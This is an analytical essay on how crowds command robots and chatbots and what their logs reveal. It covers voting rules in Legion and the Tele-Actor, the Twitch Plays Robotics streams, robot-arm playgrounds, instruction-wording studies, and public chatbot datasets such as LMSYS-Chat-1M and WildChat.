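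The workers had to drive a small robot with a webcam around obstacles to a tea kettle a few feet away. In another task, they copied a handwritten table into a spreadsheet. Lasecki and colleagues tested each rule ten times and stopped any run that reached ten minutes.

| Rule | Robot reached the kettle | Average time | Spreadsheet correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker alone | 4 of 10 | 56 seconds | Not tested |
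| Every input in order | 8 of 10 | 206 seconds | Not tested |
| Vote each second | 8 of 10 | 232 seconds | 0 of 10 |
| Random worker, replaced when idle | 10 of 10 | 166 seconds | 9 of 10 |
| Leader chosen by agreement | 10 of 10 | 102 seconds | 9 of 10 |

A single worker was fastest but often left before finishing. Putting one person in charge at a time, with replacements ready, worked better than mixing everyone's commands. Voting can fail even when every voter has a sensible plan, because a crowd that votes to go left around a box one second and right the next can drive the robot into it. Voting worked worse on the spreadsheet because people could fill in the cells in any order and had a whole keyboard of commands to choose from.

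Ten runs are too few to distinguish between eight and ten successes, but chance can't plausibly explain the difference between zero and nine on the spreadsheet task. The results are mostly about coordination rather than trolling, because workers could earn up to ten cents extra for agreeing with the crowd and finishing quickly, and so had little reason to sabotage the task. On average, only about three workers voted in any second of the robot task, too few for a reliable vote. On a public site, a troll could agree with the crowd until he became leader and then drive the robot off the table, so the leader rule needs a speed limit and an emergency stop.

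Some workers emailed to complain that the robot wasn't following their instructions, when in fact the crowd had overruled them. Lasecki and colleagues suspected that people who felt ignored left sooner. If so, a crowd will look more and more unanimous as its dissenters leave.

### Voting on a picture and scoring the voters

Ken Goldberg, who had helped build the Telegarden, also worked on the Tele-Actor, a person or robot with a camera that goes where an online audience sends it. The patent *Remote collaborative control and direction* (Goldberg, Donath and colleagues, 2011) describes a way of steering it called Spatial Dynamic Voting. Voters saw a still picture from the camera with a question such as "Where should we go next?" and had about a minute to click on a place in the picture. Every 6 to 20 seconds, the system showed them where everyone had clicked, and they could move their marks.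 At the end, it grouped neighbouring marks and sent the Tele-Actor to the place with the largest group.

Grouping avoids one problem with free text, because people who click on different corners of the same door still count as agreeing. The patent also measures how concentrated the votes are by dividing the share of votes inside the groups by the share of the picture they cover. If 80% of the votes fall in 5% of the picture, the score is 0.8 ÷ 0.05 = 16, while evenly spread votes score about 1. A high score means people clicked close together, but they may have done so because they could see each other's marks.

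Goldberg, Song and colleagues (2004), in *Unsupervised scoring for scalable Internet-based collaborative teleoperation*, also scored individual voters. Their method had no correct answer to compare votes with, so it relied on how the votes clustered and how fast people responded. They tested it on an online version of Twister, the party game in which players put their hands and feet on coloured spots. Two online teams each directed a real person, and a team that couldn't agree lost its turn. According to the Archive of Digital Art, voters earned a "leadership score" for how quickly they anticipated their team's consensus.

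This is a good way to make people pay attention but a bad way to learn what they want. A voter who wants to see the garden but expects the others to choose the staircase will score better by clicking on the staircase. The incentive does little harm in Twister, where everyone on a team wants the same thing. The patent suggests another incentive, in which the actor may refuse a command and its backers lose some of their votes for several rounds. That penalty at least depends on the actor's judgment of the command rather than on its popularity.

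Tang (2002), in *The Tele-Reporter*, describes an early trial without scoring at MIT in spring 2001, in which guests at a sponsors' lunch typed suggestions for a human actor and voted on them. A suggestion won at once if more than half of the users backed it. Otherwise, the most popular one won after five minutes. The voters were often split and waited for the five minutes to pass. Within a few minutes, the guests had gone from suggesting that the actor talk to a named person to suggesting "Stand on a chair and bark like a dog".

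Tang blames the lack of a goal and also the equal weighting of votes, which let a few disruptive users sway the group. The lack of a goal is the more convincing explanation. A silly command could win only with more votes than any sensible one, and Tang reports that the audience enjoyed giving silly commands. If most of the audience wanted barking, giving more weight to users who agreed with the majority would have produced more of it.

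A person can also merge the commands. *BeeMe* (Pescetelli, Cebrian and Rahwan, 2020) describes an online game at Halloween 2018 in which two crowds, with 683 active chat users between them, each guided a person around the MIT campus to solve a mystery. The site had a voting system, but players used the chat because it was faster. Human operators read the chat and passed on commands. They were told to send only commands the crowd had agreed on, but the command they sent was among the crowd's most frequent suggestions only 36% of the time for one crowd and 22% for the other.

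The operators may have been overloaded or trying to move the story along, and both crowds finished the game. But players noticed, and one complained that "nobody said to make tea". A person can recognise that two differently worded requests mean the same thing, and a language model could now do this too, but either may also favour a request that only one player made. A researcher reading a log of the actions in BeeMe would learn at least as much about the operators as about the players.

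### Keeping the losing votes

Even when a vote works perfectly, the machine carries out only the winning command. Suppose that in each of 1,000 rounds, 60% of people vote for "forward", 25% for "pick up the cup" and 15% for "spin". The robot goes forward 1,000 times. If the operator records only the robot's actions, the log will omit the votes for "pick up the cup" and "spin", just as it can omit refused commands.

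Feedback has the same gap. Viewers can judge how well the robot moves forward, but they never see it reach for the cup, so a builder gets a thousand rounds of feedback on one skill and none on the other. This also applies to Twitch Plays Robotics under both of its rules for selecting commands. Voting arenas such as Chatbot Arena have less of this problem because visitors see both systems' attempts. Every tenth round, a crowd-driven robot could carry out a random losing command, as long as it was safe, so that viewers could judge some of those too.

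Votes are poor evidence of what people want if people copy each other. When early versions of Legion showed workers which command the crowd had chosen, workers began to copy it to raise their agreement scores, and the quality of their input fell. Lasecki and colleagues then showed workers only whether Legion had last followed their command or the crowd's. Even without a bonus for agreeing, people may join the leading side because they want to win or assume that the others know better.

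Suppose ten people vote before a tally appears, six for the door and four for the stairs, and the next 90 all back the leader. The door wins by 96 to 4, but only ten people chose independently. If two of the six had preferred the stairs, the stairs would have won by the same margin. Hiding the tally until each person has voted prevents this. An operator who thinks the tally is part of the fun can hide it from a random half of the voters and measure how much the two halves differ, provided that votes don't appear in a shared chat.

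Every ballot, like every refused command, should therefore have its own log entry, separate from the machine's action. Spatial Dynamic Voting already recorded who placed each mark, where and when. The operator should also record any tally the voter could see, and keep earlier choices when people change their votes. A separate entry for each round can hold the rule, any weights, the winning command and what the machine did.

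With these records, an analyst can apply a different rule to the same ballots and check, for example, whether a few busy accounts decided the result. This works for only one round at a time, because a different winning command would have put the robot somewhere else and changed what people typed next.

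## What people ask robots to do

Few playgrounds have published enough of these records to show what people ask robots to do. The main exception is Twitch Plays Robotics, which streamed simulated robots on Twitch in 2015, 2017 and 2019–20. The University of Vermont's *Twitch Plays Robotics* page describes it as a community project "to teach robots language", funded by the US National Science Foundation. Viewers could type almost any command, and they mostly asked for movements such as jumping and walking. The researchers described their rules in enough detail to show how far the rules led viewers to ask for movements.

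### Three minutes to choose a command

Anetsberger and Bongard opened the first version on 29 October 2015. They recruited viewers through Reddit and closed the stream after 22 days because hardly anyone was still using it. Viewers saw one robot at a time on a bare floor. Every hour the stream switched between a simple body, with three segments and two hinges, and a more complex one with four legs and six hinges.

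Viewers proposed commands by typing them into the chat. The program counted proposals for three minutes, and the most popular one became the command for the next three minutes. During that time, viewers watched six robots for 30 seconds each and judged whether each one had obeyed.

Twitch showed the stream 10 to 20 seconds late, so viewers were often judging a robot that the computer had already replaced. To make clear which robot each judgement was about, the researchers coloured successive robots blue, orange and violet. A viewer who thought the blue robot had obeyed typed "by", and one who thought it hadn't typed "bn". The program accepted judgements only of the current robot and the one before it. Any operator with a delayed stream could easily do the same.

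In all, 424 people sent 8,943 proposals and 7,503 judgements, and 266 different commands won at least one round. "Jump" won 385 rounds, followed by "walk forward" (58), "move forward" (41), "run" (26) and "crawl forward" (20). These figures count the rounds each command won, not how often people typed it. A command can win many rounds by narrow margins, so "jump" may have had a much smaller lead in the chat.

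Calling this a vote may also mislead. The program showed 57,108 robots at six per command, which makes about 9,500 rounds with an average of less than one proposal each. People presumably came in bursts, leaving many rounds without voters and often letting one person choose the command alone.

Some of the proposals weren't commands. The program treated almost any chat message of 3 to 29 characters as a proposal, so "this is weird" would have counted as one. Stray remarks probably won few rounds when other people were voting, but they make the total of 8,943 hard to interpret.

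The robots in this version weren't learning and couldn't respond to commands. The program swung their joints at random whatever the viewers had chosen, so a robot jumped only by luck. Of all the judgements, 28% were positive, which shows how often random movement looked like obedience to the people watching.

Anetsberger and Bongard noticed that the most popular commands suited the robots' bodies, and that few people asked for something like "clap your hands". They suggest that viewers adapted to what the robots could do, much as adults simplify their speech for a small child. That may be part of the explanation, but viewers kept asking for jumps even though they seldom got one. About 78% of the "jump" robots that anyone judged received only "no" judgements. In the 2019–20 version, "clapping" was also one of the five most popular commands.

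### Evolving robots and weighted lotteries

The second version ran for 31 days in July and August 2017 and had 550 users, who gave 516 different commands. According to *Morphology dictates a robot's ability to ground crowd-proposed language*, viewers saw ten kinds of body, including a snake, a ball with a pendulum inside and several branching shapes. These robots' controllers did receive each command, but only as a randomly assigned number between −1 and 1, so "jump" and "hop" were no more likely to get similar numbers than "jump" and "stop".

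The robots could also evolve. The program repeatedly picked two of them and compared their records. If one had done better on both obedience and popularity, without having had more trials, a slightly altered copy of it replaced the other.

Viewers could now judge separately whether a robot had obeyed and whether they liked it. They sent 12,247 verdicts on obedience and 4,982 on liking. Separating the two was a good idea because someone who enjoys watching a robot fall over can say so without claiming that it jumped, and the researchers can then keep entertainment value out of the training data. Unfortunately, the program used both kinds of verdict to decide which robots survived, so a robot that obeyed perfectly but bored people could not replace a more popular one.

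Users earned one point for every command or judgement, and the screen listed the five highest scorers. The points rewarded quantity, since a viewer who typed "by" without looking earned as much as one who watched for the full 30 seconds. Unlike Legion's bonuses, the points at least didn't reward agreement with other users.

The program ranked the commands in the on-screen top five by comparing judgements from the first and second halves of the period in which people had been typing the command:

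**score = (yes − no in the second half) − (yes − no in the first half)**

The researchers meant this score to show which commands the robots were learning, but it can also rise when more people take part. Suppose a command gets 10 yeses and 5 noes in the first half, then 40 yeses and 20 noes in the second. The robots obeyed two times in three in both halves, yet the score is (40 − 20) − (10 − 5) = 15. A busy weekend could therefore push a command onto the list. Comparing the percentage of yeses in each half would have avoided this.

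The third version, which Matthews and Bongard describe, ran from 29 May 2019 to 13 March 2020. It showed two robots side by side, and viewers typed the first letter of the colour of the more obedient one. The program recorded a positive judgement of that robot and a negative one of the other. People often find it easier to compare two things than to judge one alone, but in this format viewers could not report that neither robot had moved.

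Proposals now had to begin with an asterisk, which kept ordinary chat out of the count. The program also rejected commands containing words outside its language model's vocabulary and notified the person who typed them.

The researchers replaced the three-minute vote with a lottery:

**chance of a command = times people had proposed it ÷ all proposals so far**

If people had made 600 proposals, 60 of them for "walking" and one for "math", "walking" would come up in 10% of trials and "math" in 1 of 600. Under the old rule, "math" would have appeared only if it had won a round. The drawback was that old proposals never expired, so a command that was popular in June kept its share of the lottery the following March unless new proposals diluted it, even if everyone who had wanted it had left.

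During these nine months, 1,058 people typed something in the chat, and 827 of them judged at least one robot. They proposed 641 commands, and the most popular were "walking", "jumping", "running", "clapping" and "rolling".

| | 2015 | 2017 | 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 424 | 550 | 1,058 |
| Different commands | 266 (winners only) | 516 | 641 |
| How the program chose a command | Most proposals in three minutes | The same, or "move" if there were none | Lottery weighted by all past proposals |
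| What viewers judged | Whether the robot obeyed | Whether it obeyed, and whether they liked it | Which of two robots obeyed better |
| How the robots moved | At random | Evolved controllers | Evolved controllers and bodies |

### What the judgements could teach

Trolls, jokers and careless viewers could have made the judgements worthless. To check, the researchers trained models to predict the judgements from the robots' movements. If viewers had been typing at random, a model could not have predicted their judgements any better than the same judgements shuffled among the robots.

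For the 2015 data, Anetsberger and Bongard replayed 1,712 "jump" robots in the simulator and recorded when each part of the body touched the floor. They trained a small neural network on half of the robots, then tested whether it could predict the balance of yeses and noes for the other half. Most robots had received only noes, so a model could have looked accurate by always predicting "no". To prevent this, they gave the robots with at least one yes the same total weight in the score as all the others. They repeated the procedure 100 times for each body, with a new random split each time.

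The models predicted the real judgements better than the shuffled ones for both bodies. Robots that spent less time touching the floor also tended to get more yeses. The p-values are probably too low, because the 100 splits reused the same robots and so weren't independent. Still, the correlation makes sense and is unlikely to be an accident, so enough viewers were judging honestly for "jump" to mean leaving the ground.

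The 2017 researchers ran a similar test with "move" and "stop". They combined the two sets of judgements by assuming that a robot that disobeyed "stop" would have obeyed "move". They had enough data for eight of the ten bodies, and the models beat the shuffled control for all of these except a four-legged robot.

This was an easier test in some ways, since any motion counts as obeying "move". The researchers also trained and tested the models only on robots that had received all yeses or all noes, which excluded those that divided viewers. In the chat, one viewer complained that a blue robot was walking when the command was "run", and another replied, "thats how i run". Both could have been honest. An operator who treats everyone who disagrees with the majority as a troll would lose some of the most informative judgements.

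By 2019 the researchers were testing whether robots behaved similarly when given commands with similar meanings. They now represented each word by a list of 300 numbers from a language model called word2vec, which gives similar lists to words that people use in similar contexts. The distance between two lists measures the difference in meaning. To measure the difference in behaviour, Matthews and Bongard used cases where viewers had compared the same two robots on both commands. The distance between "dance" and "dancing", for example, was 0 if the robot that won at one always won at the other, and 1 if it always lost.

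Across all pairs of commands, the correlation between meaning and behaviour was 0.002, essentially zero. When the researchers kept only comparisons with a minimum number of judgements, a correlation appeared at many thresholds above 12. The strongest was 0.247, at a threshold of 34. Even that is weak, since differences in meaning accounted for only roughly 6% (0.247 squared) of the variation in the ranking of behavioural differences.

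A stricter threshold removes noise but also changes which commands are in the sample. Commands with many judgements are the popular ones, and Matthews and Bongard acknowledge that people may have favoured commands that happened to produce consistent behaviour. They also checked the six largest families of related robots separately and found the link in only one. I read this result as a warning about sample size and only weak evidence that the robots understood words.

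The robots also barely improved. In 2017 the researchers didn't see them learn to obey more commands over time. Robots that had adapted to one command tended to die out when the next one came, and a single number probably gave a controller too little information to tell hundreds of commands apart. In 2019–20 the correlation between the age of a robot's lineage and its average judgement was only 0.126. Almost 60% of new robots received only negative judgements before the program removed them, compared with about 40% of robots whose lineages had survived for three generations or more. This was a small improvement over random search for nine months of work.

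One reason was that the judgements were spread too thinly. The stream ran through more than two million trials in 2019–20, and viewers judged only 28,409, or about 1.2%. The judged trials involved 8,345 robots, two at a time, so each was judged in only about seven trials on average, often for different commands. The program kept showing robots all night, even when nobody was watching. It would have learned more by showing robots only when people were typing, and by repeating the same few robots and commands until several people had judged each one.

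### Reading the popular commands

"Move" received more trials than any other command in 2017, but the program used it whenever nobody had typed anything for three minutes. That must have happened often on a stream that ran day and night, so the count doesn't show that "move" was the viewers' favourite. The researchers also supplied the first two commands in 2019, "moving" and "being interesting". A log should record whether each command came from a person, a default or the operator, so that analysts don't mistake an empty chat for a strong preference.

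Split votes affect the 2015 ranking too, because people can ask a robot to go somewhere in many ways but will mostly ask for a jump by typing "jump". "Walk forward", "move forward" and "crawl forward" together won 119 rounds, twice as many as the best of them won alone. If their wins are combined, "jump" still leads in the published figures, but by about three to one rather than almost seven to one. The three commands might have won more rounds if the program had pooled their votes.

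The audience had also come to a site about teaching robots. Some people may have typed "jump" because it is a good word to teach, whether or not they cared about jumping. It is short, and viewers can easily see whether the robot has left the floor. The robots also had nothing to fetch or clean. The first version put them on a bare floor, and the third usually added only a cube or a rolling ball.

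The most cautious conclusion is that when people can type any command to an unfamiliar robot on an empty floor, they mostly ask for familiar whole-body movements. This happened in both 2015 and 2019–20, with different robots and different rules for choosing commands, so it probably isn't the result of one particular design. But these people were curious viewers of simulated robots, so the finding doesn't show whether a company's customers want a robot that jumps.

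### Real arms and current AI models

BluPe, the site with real robot arms, offers visitors more options, including a set of objects and AI models that can interpret a full sentence. Visitors can have ChatGPT or Claude control the arms, or choose "No AI — just wiggle arms". The model uses the camera images to choose a move, then waits for feedback from the robot before choosing the next one. Visitors can read short notes on the model's decisions as they watch.

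Each visitor gets two free runs, then has to sign in with a ChatGPT account or run the software through their own AI subscription. The second option involves pasting instructions into a coding assistant, so the people who come back most often are likely to be programmers. The free runs should come from a broader group, so they are the better sample of what newcomers ask for.

One visitor controls the arms for a whole session, which removes most of the problems of the Twitch vote. Other people can't outvote the visitor's prompt, and the video shows what the arms did next. However, the page doesn't seem to include a question about whether the run did what the visitor wanted. An analyst could see from the video that the block ended up on the plate, but not that the visitor had wanted the arms to build a tower. One question at the end of each session would help, especially if visitors could say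 separately whether they had enjoyed the run and whether the arms had followed the prompt, as in the 2017 version of Twitch Plays Robotics.

BluPe publishes its runs as a dataset, and Hugging Face, the site that hosts it, lists the account under the name Andrew Lyubovsky. Anyone who tallies the prompts should put three kinds of run aside before looking for favourites:

- runs with the suggested task, "place green block on plate", left unchanged
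- runs in which the visitor chose to wiggle the arms without AI
- repeat attempts by the same visitor at the same task

The third kind matters because a failure can make a task look popular. If one person gives up on stacking two blocks after five attempts, and another succeeds at folding a cloth on the first try, counting attempts makes stacking look five times as popular as folding.

The objects on the table also limit the tally. BluPe's operators have recorded five hours of demonstrations of moving and stacking blocks, so blocks are clearly a large part of the set-up, and visitors who see them will ask for something to do with them. The operators also offer to set up specific tasks on request. Those requests could be more revealing than most of the prompts, because the visitor has to think of something that isn't already on the table and write in to ask for it.

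### People with a task to give

Two studies from 2026 looked at how people instruct a robot when they have a task for it. They are useful because the researchers knew more about what each person meant than an ordinary log records. However, neither study used a public playground, and neither can show which tasks people want most.

Li and Porfirio (2026), in *Distill*, recruited 61 people online to instruct a robot in a simulated hospital. They gave 30 of them two outcomes to achieve in any order: a patient had to have ibuprofen, and a doctor had to have an X-ray file. The other 31 chose their own tasks. Everyone first wrote their request in ordinary language, then built it as a list of steps chosen from a menu.

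The system deleted any step that a later one implied, though users could restore it. For example, a robot must pick up ibuprofen before delivering it, so the user doesn't need to list the pickup. Users then marked whether they cared about each action or only its result, and then specified which steps had to happen in order.

People included many more steps than the robot needed. Among those who successfully specified the two given outcomes, the system cut the average list from 9.5 steps to 4.5. For people who chose their own tasks, it cut the list from 5.9 steps to 3.1. Extra steps can cause problems. In Li and Porfirio's example, a robot has to take medicine to room 1201 and hand it to the patient. If the patient is in the corridor, a robot that follows the steps literally goes past them to the room and then has to come back.

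When the researchers moved objects around the simulated hospital, the robot took an average of 25.1 steps with users' original lists for the given task and 17.8 with their final revised lists. Even after revision, only 21 of 28 people's lists achieved both outcomes, although the researchers had stated them outright.

People's wording was a poor guide to the order in which they wanted steps done. Among those given a set task, 77% used words such as "then" or "after", although the researchers had not asked for any order. Some of them did want a particular order, including one who said that a patient should get medicine before staff got files. Among people who chose their own tasks, only 23% used such words. Of the 22 people in that group whose words suggested either an order or a free choice of order, only 13 later arranged their steps to match. The sample is small, and because the researchers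 counted matches generously, wording may be an even worse guide than this result suggests.

Automatically tidying commands can remove steps that users want to keep. In the group with their own tasks, 40% of users restored at least one step that the system had removed. Some may have misunderstood what the robot could work out for itself, but others had preferences about how it did the job. One person in the other group said "the procedure is more important than the end result for me". An operator who reduces every command to its intended outcome before storing it would lose that preference.

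Xu and Wu (2026), in *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, found that people tended to do the opposite and leave steps out. They showed 50 students videos of a robot doing 15 tasks and had them write how they would ask another person to do the same, which produced 750 instructions. They chose a human listener because people may speak more literally to a robot, so the instructions show how people talk before they adapt to a machine.

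Xu and Wu broke each task into separate movements, each with an action, an object and a destination, and used three measures:

**coverage = parts mentioned at all ÷ parts needed**

**directness = parts named outright ÷ parts needed**

**separation = movements described separately ÷ movements needed**

Suppose a banana, an apple and a pear are on a table and someone says "put all the fruit in the bowl". The task needs three movements, each with an action, an object and a destination, which makes nine parts. The sentence covers all nine, so coverage is 1. It names the action and the destination but leaves the robot to find the fruit, so directness (which they call "groundedness") is 6 ÷ 9, or 0.67. It describes all three movements together, so separation (which they call "decomposition") is 1 ÷ 3, or 0.33.

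| Movements in the task | Average words | Coverage | Directness | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9.1 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Two | 12.7 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Three or more | 15.8 | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

People wrote less than twice as much for the longest tasks as for the shortest, because they relied on the listener to look around and work out the steps. How they did this depended on the task. When each object needed its own instruction, 63% of descriptions listed the movements one by one. When one rule covered every object, such as putting all the black ones in a bin, only 12% did. When the task had an obvious purpose, such as tidying up toys, 55% of instructions stated that purpose rather than the actions or the final arrangement.

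The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because their participants worked under different conditions. Li and Porfirio's users added steps when they had a menu of steps and a robot to program, while Xu and Wu's students left steps out when they had a text box and imagined talking to a person. A playground with a menu will therefore tend to collect too much detail, and one with a text box too little, even if visitors to both want the same things. Comparing the two playgrounds' logs word for word would be misleading, so it would be better to compare the end state each visitor wanted.

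### How robots fail on ordinary requests

Xu and Wu also tested how much the missing information hurts robots' performance. They ran three robot policies on 120 simulated tasks, ten times for each version of the command. A language model wrote these versions in the style of the students' instructions. When 20 other people tried to pick the human instruction from a pair, they were right 52.8% of the time, barely better than guessing. The table shows results for π0.5, the most successful of the three policies, when the command described each movement separately.

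| What the command gives | Example from the study | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Action, object and destination | "Pick up the banana and place it in the bowl" | 38.0% |
| A description the robot must match to the scene | "Put the yellow fruit in the container" | 35.2% |
| Only the final state | "The banana should be in the bowl" | 33.5% |
| An action with the object or destination missing | "Put the yellow mug and the blue cup away" | 26.9% |
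| Only a purpose | "I want to clear the table" | 22.8% |

The policy did fairly well when it could find the missing information by looking, but much worse when it had to guess the person's goal. On tasks with several movements, π0.5 also succeeded less often when the command combined them into a phrase such as "all the yellow objects" (13.1%) than when it listed each one (23.5%). People naturally use such phrases for long tasks.

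But even with complete commands, π0.5 failed 62% of the time. Giving the commands one at a time instead of all at once raised the success rate of another policy, π0-FAST, from 8.2% to 19.5% on tasks with several movements. Moving the arm back to its starting position between commands added another 11.8 percentage points to π0.5's success rate. The words were the same in each case, so the policies must have had trouble carrying out tasks they had already received in full.

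An analyst therefore can't assume that a failed run means the command was vague, or that a successful one means the robot understood what the visitor wanted. The figures also come from policies trained on short robot commands. The general AI models on BluPe may be better at working out that clearing a table involves moving the mug, but this won't necessarily help them grip it.

Failed runs, like refused commands, will gradually change how visitors word their requests in a public log. A visitor who types "clear the table" and sees the arm stall will probably try "pick up the white mug" next. If that works, the visitor may start with a specific command next time, and others watching may copy it. After a few months the log would be full of precise instructions about mugs, and it would look as though people wanted mugs picked up rather than a clear table.

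Keeping each visitor's first command helps here too, but the log also needs an image of the scene when the command was given, because "put the rest over there" can't be interpreted without one. Before the robot moves, the operator could ask the visitor, "How will you know it has worked?" Someone who types "jump" might answer that the robot will be on the other side of the mat. Asking every visitor would be tiresome, but asking a random one in ten would provide a sample of intended outcomes to compare with the commands.

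## What people ask chatbots and software agents to do

Public chatbots have produced much larger logs than public robots, and two free chatbot sites have each released at least a million conversations. Visitors to those sites asked for a lot of code, fiction and sexual material, while people who use ordinary commercial chatbots more often ask for advice and facts. This difference comes partly from who visits the free sites and partly from scripts that used them as a free service. An analyst therefore has to separate people's requests from scripted ones before using the logs to study what people want.

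### LMSYS-Chat-1M

Between April and August 2023, a group led from the University of California, Berkeley let anyone chat with 25 language models on a free website. Visitors could talk to one model or compare two in Chatbot Arena. They didn't have to register, but they had to accept terms of use that let the researchers publish what they typed. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) released a million of these conversations in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*. The researchers kept people interested by regularly publishing a leaderboard of the models, which would mainly attract people who care which model is best.

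The conversations came from 210,479 IP addresses, an average of about 4.8 conversations per address. An IP address identifies an internet connection, so it is only a rough stand-in for a person. Visitors wrote in 154 languages, but *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) reports that 78% of the conversations were in English.

Zheng and colleagues used a program to group similar prompts from 100,000 English conversations into 20 clusters. Five clusters concerned coding and software, which the researchers describe as the majority of questions. Three contained unsafe requests, and most of the others covered ordinary uses such as general knowledge, business and writing. Two clusters were full of near-identical prompts that someone had probably submitted with a script.

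The researchers removed prompts shorter than 32 characters or longer than 1,536 before clustering. This is a reasonable way to tidy the clusters, but it excludes messages like "hi" and "who made you?" as well as long documents pasted in for editing. The clusters therefore probably understate both idle chat and serious work.

An automatic filter from OpenAI flagged 54,427 conversations, or 5.4%, as potentially harmful, and 33,968 of those as sexual. The researchers found many harmful messages that the filter had missed, so the true figures are higher.

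The share of conversations flagged also depended heavily on the model. Vicuna-13B, the site's default for much of this period, accounted for 49% of all conversations, and the filter flagged something the user wrote in about 3% of them. For Vicuna-33B, a larger version, the figure was 23%, mostly for sexual content. Vicuna-33B nearly always complied with these requests, so people who wanted erotic stories may have tried several models and settled on one that would write them. A few very persistent users could also have produced this pattern. Either way, the site would have recorded a different amount of interest in sex if it had offered a different set of models.

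### WildChat

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, collected WildChat through two chatbots on Hugging Face. Visitors could use OpenAI's GPT models for free if they agreed to let the institute collect and share their conversations. The 2024 release has 1,039,785 conversations in 68 languages, from about 205,000 IP addresses. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) counts 478,498 of them, or 46%, as English. Automatic filters flagged just over a tenth of users' messages as toxic, a label that includes sexual content.

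Washington Post journalists Jeremy Merrill and Rachel Lerman categorized a random sample of 458 WildChat queries. Willison (2024) reports that 21% were creative writing and role-play, 18% homework, 17% searches and other inquiries, 15% work and business, and 7% coding.

The enlarged 2025 version, WildChat-4.8M, runs to 31 July 2025. It comprises 4.8 million conversations, but the open download has only about 3.2 million because the institute put those flagged as toxic in a separate, restricted release. The open version therefore greatly underrepresents requests for sexual material.

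The open release is also a poor record of conversation. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) found that 39% of its conversations began with a template, which they defined as a 500-character opening that appeared in at least 100 conversations. One template, which appeared 145,547 times, asked for prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. Others asked the chatbot to extract financial terms from text or check whether a passage was a job advertisement. People had evidently connected their own software to the free chatbot.

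Removing the templates multiplies the share of every other kind of request by 1 ÷ 0.61, or about 1.6. A topic that makes up 2% of the whole file and never appears in a template would make up 3.3% of what remains.

But some templates carried messages from real people. The most common one, with 200,698 conversations, had the model act as Zexy, a member of a group chat for the online game Blockman Go. If real players were talking to Zexy, these conversations record genuine play. Those players probably never saw WildChat's consent page, though, since whoever ran the bot would have agreed to it.

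Usage was also highly concentrated. Hicke and Tomlinson removed 3,099 addresses that had more than 161 conversations or appeared in too many places or languages to be one person. These were 0.17% of the addresses but accounted for 21% of the conversations. The remaining addresses averaged 1.4 conversations each. That average may be misleading because one operator may have used many addresses, since the number of addresses jumped in the same periods as the scripted traffic.

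Researchers who reuse these logs often remove more. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* excluded adversarial, explicit and unclassifiable conversations before drawing its sample. *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026) dropped LMSYS clusters on sexual role-play, factual-consistency checks and sentences about job roles. These exclusions were reasonable because neither study was designed to measure demand, but a reader who treats the remaining conversations as representative of the public will think visitors were much better behaved than they were.

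### Newer collections

By 2026 both logs were useful mainly as history, because most of the conversations were with models that people no longer use. Newer collections use other methods to recruit people.

*ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of 142,808 conversations that users of five commercial chatbots made public through links. About 73% of the conversations in a language-filtered release came from ChatGPT, according to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026). People who share a link have already seen the answer and decided it was worth showing to someone, so the collection probably contains a larger share of funny, impressive and outrageous exchanges than ordinary use does. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats ShareChat as evidence of what people make public rather than of how they use chatbots in private, which seems right.

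The newest large collection is Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, which published its first findings in October 2026. A panel of 73,852 people in the United States agreed to share their ChatGPT conversations for the 12 months to June 2026, and the figures cover 3.4 million conversations by 65,689 adults. Health was the largest subject, at one conversation in ten, ahead of work and making images. Its share rose to about one in eight at 5 or 6 in the morning. A playground's log would be unlikely to show this, because few people would visit a public testbed before dawn to ask a health question. The true share could be higher, since some people with embarrassing illnesses presumably declined to join the panel.

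For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people used European data-protection rights to request their ChatGPT histories, which they donated to the researchers. The histories contained 825,000 interactions, an average of 2,750 per person. This much data per person is excellent for following how someone's habits change, but 300 people are too few to show how common an unusual request is.

### Comparing the logs with ordinary use

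The best comparison comes from Hicke and Tomlinson, who had access to conversations with Microsoft's consumer chatbot, Bing Copilot. They applied the same labels to WildChat and to about 12,000 Copilot users from April to September 2024. They used only WildChat conversations from before September 2024, which avoided most of the scripted traffic.

Among people active on ten days or fewer, WildChat users asked for programming 2.8 times as often as Copilot users and for creative writing 6 times as often. Copilot users asked about travel 5 times as often and about home and car repairs 4 times as often. WildChat users were more like Copilot's most active users, but even those Copilot users asked for much less programming (8.9%) and creative writing (6.4%).

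Practical guidance was the largest category of messages in *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025), the largest study of ChatGPT. Tutoring, which is part of that category, made up about 10% of all messages. The United Nations University summarises the study in *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* and *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Newer figures are in Rijo's *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (2026), which reports on data that OpenAI released in October, and in Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report*, which covers its Claude models.

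| Log | Figures from | Programming | Writing | Advice | Role-play and play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, infrequent users to August 2024 | Hicke and Tomlinson | 14.5% | 21.6% creative, 1.0% professional | No category | 2.4% small talk |
| WildChat, 458 queries | Willison | 7% | 21% creative, including role-play | No category | Counted as writing |
| Bing Copilot, infrequent users in 2024 | Hicke and Tomlinson | 5.1% | 3.5% creative, 1.0% professional | No category | 2.4% small talk |
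| ChatGPT, 2025 study | UNU and UNU | 4.2% | 24% | 29% practical guidance | 0.4% games and role-play |
| ChatGPT, October 2026 data | Rijo | 4.6% | 21% | 28.1% practical advice | Not given |
| Claude chat and Cowork, 2026 | Anthropic | About 17%, including other technical work | 15% documents and reports | 11% guidance | Not given |

The rows measure different things. The Hicke and Tomlinson figures are averages over users, so a few heavy users can't dominate them, while the ChatGPT rows are shares of messages. Anthropic sorts conversations by what Claude produced, so a request for advice that ends in a written plan might count as a document. The two WildChat rows give very different figures for coding, probably because their samples and definitions differ. The gap is too large to be plausibly explained by chance in a sample of 458.

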